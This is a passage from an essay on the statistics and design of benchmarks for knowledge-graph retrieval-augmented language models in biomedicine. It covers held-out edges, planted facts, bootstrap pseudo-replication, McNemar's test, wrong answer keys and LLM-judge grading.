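Real new facts were easier to guess than invented ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without retrieval, the models still matched about 84% of them to the right condition, because official drug names contain clues. The ending "-drostat", for example, points to high blood pressure. The one clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right once in 12 attempts. A question set that uses recent approvals to keep out remembered facts should therefore hide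 the drug names or check that the score without retrieval is near chance.

Holding out edges tests what remains when the record itself is gone. For the question about duodenal ulcer and pancreatic carcinoma, whose answer is ABO, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Find every edge that links ABO to either disease, including copies from other databases and edges to narrower or wider forms of the disease.
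2. Remove these edges before the pruning step, so that other facts can take their place in the prompt.
3. Ask the question three times: closed-book, with the reduced graph and with the full graph.

If a model scored 60% over all questions with closed-book answering, 55% with the reduced graph and 85% with the full graph, for example, the removed records would add 30 points and the other retrieved facts would lower the score by five. The usual comparison reports only the net gain of 25 points. It would be more interesting if the reduced graph beat closed-book answering, since the model would then be drawing on related facts, such as other genes in the same pathway. The main difficulty is that the same link can appear in several databases. If a researcher removes an edge from the GWAS Catalog but leaves the same link from another database, the test still measures lookup. Removing a whole database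 is cruder but safer, although other databases may have copied from it.

Questions from an independent source make deletion unnecessary. The question writers work from papers, clinical practice or expert panels without looking at the graph, so the share of questions the graph can answer is itself a result. BioASQ's questions would suit SPOKE in this way. The MedQA test with PrimeKG already has this design and found no gain, but its questions depend more on clinical judgement than on single facts, so the result is weak evidence about gene questions. Sources are rarely completely independent, though. ClinGen's panels and DisGeNET's curators read many of the same articles, so a link that both accept may rest on one study.

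### Planting wrong facts

A model that copies whatever the graph contains will do well on any test with source overlap. Researchers can detect this copying by changing some retrieved facts and checking whether the model's answers change. For example, they might take a question that the model answers correctly closed-book and replace ABO with CFH, one of the distractors, in the retrieved sentence "disease duodenal ulcer associates Gene ABO". They would make the same swap in the sentence about pancreatic carcinoma and leave the answer key unchanged. The share of answers that switch to the substituted gene measures how often the model follows the context over what it has learned.

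Real errors in a graph can serve the same purpose. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) compares PrimeKG with the drugs that patients received in 183,950 hospital admissions. PrimeKG's statements that a drug treats a condition agreed well with prescribing. Its contraindications, which list the conditions in which a drug should not be used, agreed poorly, since on average doctors avoided these combinations no more than others. Prescribing data supported 649 contraindications and reliably contradicted 1,817 relations. The model followed both kinds to a similar degree, and the measured effect was +0.104 for the supported ones and +0.130 for the contradicted ones.

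Prescriptions are an imperfect standard, because a doctor may knowingly give a contraindicated drug when the alternatives are worse. But some of the contradicted edges are plain mistakes. For example, PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to another blood thinner, but fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that reaction.

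It is hard to say how often a model should follow its context. The models that scored 100% on Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's invented facts accepted everything in the graph, and a model that did the same in a clinic would repeat the error about fondaparinux. A model can only do better if the prompt gives it some reason to trust one fact more than another, such as the number of studies, the P-value or the date. Researchers could run the planted-fact test with and without KG-RAG's option to add P-values, to see whether models reject more of the weakly supported false facts without also rejecting true ones.

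## When is a difference between two scores real?

A model would probably score a few points higher or lower on another 306 questions of the same kind, so a small gap between two models may be luck. Soman and colleagues tested one such gap. With KG-RAG, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.79, although GPT-4 had led without retrieval. They call the gap significant and report a t-statistic of −47.7, N = 1000 and a P-value below 0.0001.

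A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that difference. Researchers usually call values beyond about ±2 significant. A value of −47.7 is far beyond that threshold, but the test has only 306 questions, and N is not the number of questions.

### A thousand resamples of the same answers

The 1,000 comes from bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much a score would vary from one set of questions to the next. The researcher has only one set, so a program makes new ones out of it:

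1. It picks one of the 306 questions at random, notes whether the model answered it correctly, and puts the question back.
2. It repeats this until it has a full set, in which some questions appear several times and others never.
3. It calculates the accuracy on that set.
4. It starts again, 1,000 times in all.

The spread of the 1,000 accuracies already estimates the standard error. Soman and colleagues report it as ±0.03 for GPT-4 and ±0.02 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then ran a t-test on the two lists of accuracies, as though each entry came from a separate experiment. With B resamples and spreads s₁ and s₂, that test calculates

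t = difference / √((s₁² + s₂²) / B)

The rounded figures give −0.05 / √((0.03² + 0.02²) / 1000), or about −44. The researcher can make t as large as they like by raising B, the number of resamples. With 10,000 resamples, t would be about three times as large, even though neither model had answered any more questions correctly. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had beaten GPT-4 by just one question out of 306, 1,000 resamples would still typically give a t with a magnitude of about 3, which counts as significant.

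Biologists call a similar mistake pseudo-replication. In an example from *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value*, a researcher takes three blood samples from each of ten patients and analyses them as 30 independent results. In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) describe the same problem in computer simulations, where a researcher can reach significance just by running the program enough times.

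Resampling can't remove the luck in the original sample either. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* shows this with simulated data for 1,000 people whose brain measurements were unrelated to their behaviour. Resampling these data produced the same trends in errors and replicability that an earlier study had reported from real data. In the KG-RAG test, each resample is likewise drawn from answers that already contain the five-point gap.

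*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) describes a sound bootstrap test for comparing two systems. The test resamples the question-by-question differences between their scores, averages each resample, and shifts the averages so that they centre on zero, as they would if the systems were equally good. The P-value is the share of shifted averages at least as far from zero as the observed average difference. Using more resamples makes the P-value more precise, but not systematically smaller. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) suggests 10,000 resamples for routine use, so that the result doesn't depend on the random draws.

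### The gap on 306 questions

When every answer is either right or wrong, a formula can replace the resampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). That is 0.025 for GPT-4 and 0.023 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.025² + 0.023²), or 0.034. The gap of 0.05 is then about 1.5 standard errors, with a P-value of 0.14, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven.

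Soman and colleagues say that each resample contained 150 questions drawn with replacement, but their results do not fit this. At an accuracy of 0.53, for example, 150 questions would give a spread of 0.04, but they report 0.03. All twelve spreads in their table match resampling the full set, and only one also matches 150 questions. The t-statistic also fits resampling the full set, since 150 questions would have given about −32. The program may have drawn 150 questions without replacement, which would produce nearly the same spreads as resampling the full set.

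The same formula can check the gains from retrieval on the multiple-choice questions.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | z | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with KG-RAG | −5 | 3.4 | −1.5 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-13b, with against without KG-RAG | +22 | 3.9 | 5.7 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with against without KG-RAG | +16 | 3.6 | 4.4 | below 0.001 |
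| GPT-4, with against without KG-RAG | +6 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.10 |

The gains for Llama-2-13b and GPT-3.5-Turbo are too large to be luck, but GPT-4's gain might be luck. Soman and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo follows context more closely than GPT-4, and they cite a study in which GPT-4 became less likely to follow instructions between March and June 2023. The better evidence is that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained ten points more from retrieval than GPT-4 did. That difference is borderline, with a standard error of 5.1 points and a P-value of about 0.05.

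The test's 306 questions were too few to reliably detect a five-point gap. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, includes a standard approximation for the number of questions needed to detect a given gap. By that approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 0.74 and 0.79 requires about 1,120 questions. With 306, the chance is about 31%.

### Counting the answers that changed

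Treating the two scores as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. If the models find the same questions hard, much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models on each question, and calls the added precision "free".

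Joy and Su did this for BTE-RAG with McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where one system was right and the other wrong. Let b be the number of answers that retrieval corrected and c the number that it spoiled. If retrieval made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

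The square root of McNemar's χ² is a z-value. For GPT-4o, b = 119 and c = 49, so χ² = 70²/168 = 29.2, z = 5.4 and the P-value is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. For GPT-4o mini, b = 245 and c = 47, so χ² = 198²/292 = 134, z = 11.6 and the P-value is about 10⁻³⁰. The test does not use the other 630 answers from GPT-4o and 506 from GPT-4o mini.

Pairing also narrows the range of plausible gains. GPT-4o's gain of 8.8 points has a standard error of 1.6 points when the runs are paired, compared with 2.2 if they are treated as independent. The true gain on questions of this kind is probably between 5.6 and 11.9 points. These small P-values rule out luck in the choice of questions, but a system that looks up answers in the source the questions were built from would also get small P-values.

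A smaller question set can give a clear result when most of the changes go in the same direction. On the GeneTuring questions, BTE-RAG raised GPT-4o's score by 24 points, correcting 27 answers and making three wrong, which gives z = 4.4 from only 30 changed answers.

Soman and colleagues could compare GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with McNemar's test, but outsiders can't, because the test needs both models' answers to each question and the paper's table gives only averages. The five-point gap is about 15 questions. If exactly one model was right on 57 questions or fewer, z is at least 15/√57, or about 2.0, and the gap is significant. If the models' errors were independent, there would be about 110 such questions. The true number is probably lower, because both models received facts from the same search and would tend to fail together when it missed something. The P-value of 0.14 is therefore probably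 too high, and GPT-4 may really have done worse.

Soman and colleagues' results allow 12 comparisons between models, because there are three pairs of models, two question sets, and answers with and without retrieval. The more comparisons there are, the more likely it is that at least one looks significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of trials. He then compared six real models on 1,497 general-knowledge questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of comparisons, and three did afterward.

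The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.004. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo would meet it only if there were at most 27 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

### Repeated questions count for less

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but the disease pairs that appear in both orders are not.

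Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on the two versions of a question, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 16 such pairs among the 100 visible questions, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, grows by a factor of 1 + 0.32ρ. If ρ = 1 and the other questions contain reversed pairs at the same rate, the 306 questions give the same precision as 306/1.32, or 232, independent ones. The P-value for GPT-4 against GPT-3.5-Turbo then rises from 0.14 to 0.20. Deleting one question from each pair would leave about 257 questions, so the shorter test would be more precise. The real effect is smaller because the two versions have different distractors.

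Results on questions with the same answer may also be correlated. A model that tends to pick TERT gets all the TERT questions right, whichever diseases they name. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard error on the 100 visible questions is about 1.5 times what the simple formula gives. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was three times the simple one.

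The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples all paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a 2026 finding that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small.

### What wrong keys do to true/false scores

More questions reduce luck, but they do not correct a wrong answer key. Let a be the share of true/false questions that a model answers truthfully and e the share of keys that are wrong. The model scores when it is right and the key is right, or when both are wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong keys, then

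score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong (e = 0.05), a perfect model scores 0.95 on yes/no questions and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.86, so the true gap of ten points shrinks to nine. On multiple-choice questions, wrong keys help a weak model less, because its wrong answer is marked correct only if it matches the wrong option in the key.

With KG-RAG, all three models scored 0.94 or 0.95 on the true/false questions. A perfect model would score 0.95 if 5% of the answer keys were wrong. But a mix of wrong keys and model errors is more plausible, because wrong keys alone could explain the whole shortfall only if even Llama-2-13b got essentially every question right. If 3% of the keys are wrong, for instance, a score of 0.95 means that the model is right about 98% of the time.

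The common ceiling has other possible explanations:

- The models share one search, so they all lack the same facts when it fails.
- Some statements, such as those about disputed genes, have no clear answer.
- With 311 questions, two models that both score 0.95 could differ by about three points in true ability.

Each model missed only 15 to 19 questions, so it would take little work to compare the lists of missed questions. If all three models missed the same questions and the retrieved facts do not show whether the key is correct, an expert could check those answers in the key against the literature.

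Answer-key mistakes that are unrelated to the models' own errors shrink the gap between two models but do not, on average, change which is ahead. Wrong keys can reverse a ranking when one model repeats the database's errors. Suppose that six of 100 keys are wrong because the database is wrong. Model A relies on what it learned in training and answers those six questions correctly, while Model B follows the retrieved records and repeats the errors. Model B gains six points over Model A on those questions, so it can score higher overall even if Model A gave more correct answers.

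| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers on the 94 sound questions | 92 | 90 |
| Truthful answers on the 6 questions with wrong keys | 6 | 1 |
| Questions that match the key | 92 | 95 |
| Questions answered truthfully | 98 | 91 |

Model B scores three points higher even though it is right seven times less often. If GPT-3.5-Turbo follows context more closely than GPT-4, its lead over GPT-4 with KG-RAG could have arisen partly in this way. That lead is only 15 questions, and the evidence for some of the multiple-choice answer keys is weak.

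### Exact match, similarity and a model as judge

Open questions add another source of error, because someone has to decide whether an answer matches the key. Joy and Su scored gene answers by exact match, ignoring case. This rule rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects correct ones written differently, such as "HER2" for the gene whose official symbol is ERBB2. Zhang and colleagues, who built KGQAGen, found a question whose key is "AUD", so exact match rejects "Australian dollar".

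For metabolites and drugs, Joy and Su used embedding similarity with a cutoff of 0.90, and they also tried other cutoffs. On the metabolite questions, GPT-4o gained 11.0 points from retrieval at 0.85, 11.5 at 0.90 and 14.5 at 0.95, so the conclusion does not depend on which of these cutoffs is used.

Changing the similarity cutoff can't show whether two names with similar embeddings refer to the same substance. Prednisone and prednisolone are different drugs with nearly identical names, so the rule might accept one for the other. It might also reject "acetaminophen" where the key is "paracetamol", although they are the same drug. A pharmacologist might accept the chloramphenicol palmitate that Joy and Su counted as an error, because the body converts it into chloramphenicol. Matching each answer to a standard identifier, such as its ChEBI number, would deal with synonyms, but someone would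 still have to decide whether to accept related compounds.

A language model can grade answers by meaning, which is more flexible than requiring an exact match. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to review every answer that failed exact match on their 1,079 test questions.

| Model | Exact match | With GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.9% | 12.3% |
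| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o, given the supporting facts | 82.5% | 84.9% |

The two Llama models swap ranks, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The GPT-4o rows matter more for tests of retrieval. Giving the model the supporting facts adds 37 points with exact match and 31 with the judge. A model that copies a name from the retrieved facts will usually spell it as the answer key does, so exact match exaggerates the benefit of retrieval.

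The judge also makes mistakes, and because it reviews only rejected answers, it can only raise a score. If it wrongly accepted 3% of the answers it reviewed, those errors would add 1.6 points to GPT-4o's score without the facts and 0.5 points to its score with them. Researchers can estimate this error by having people check a sample of the answers the judge accepted.
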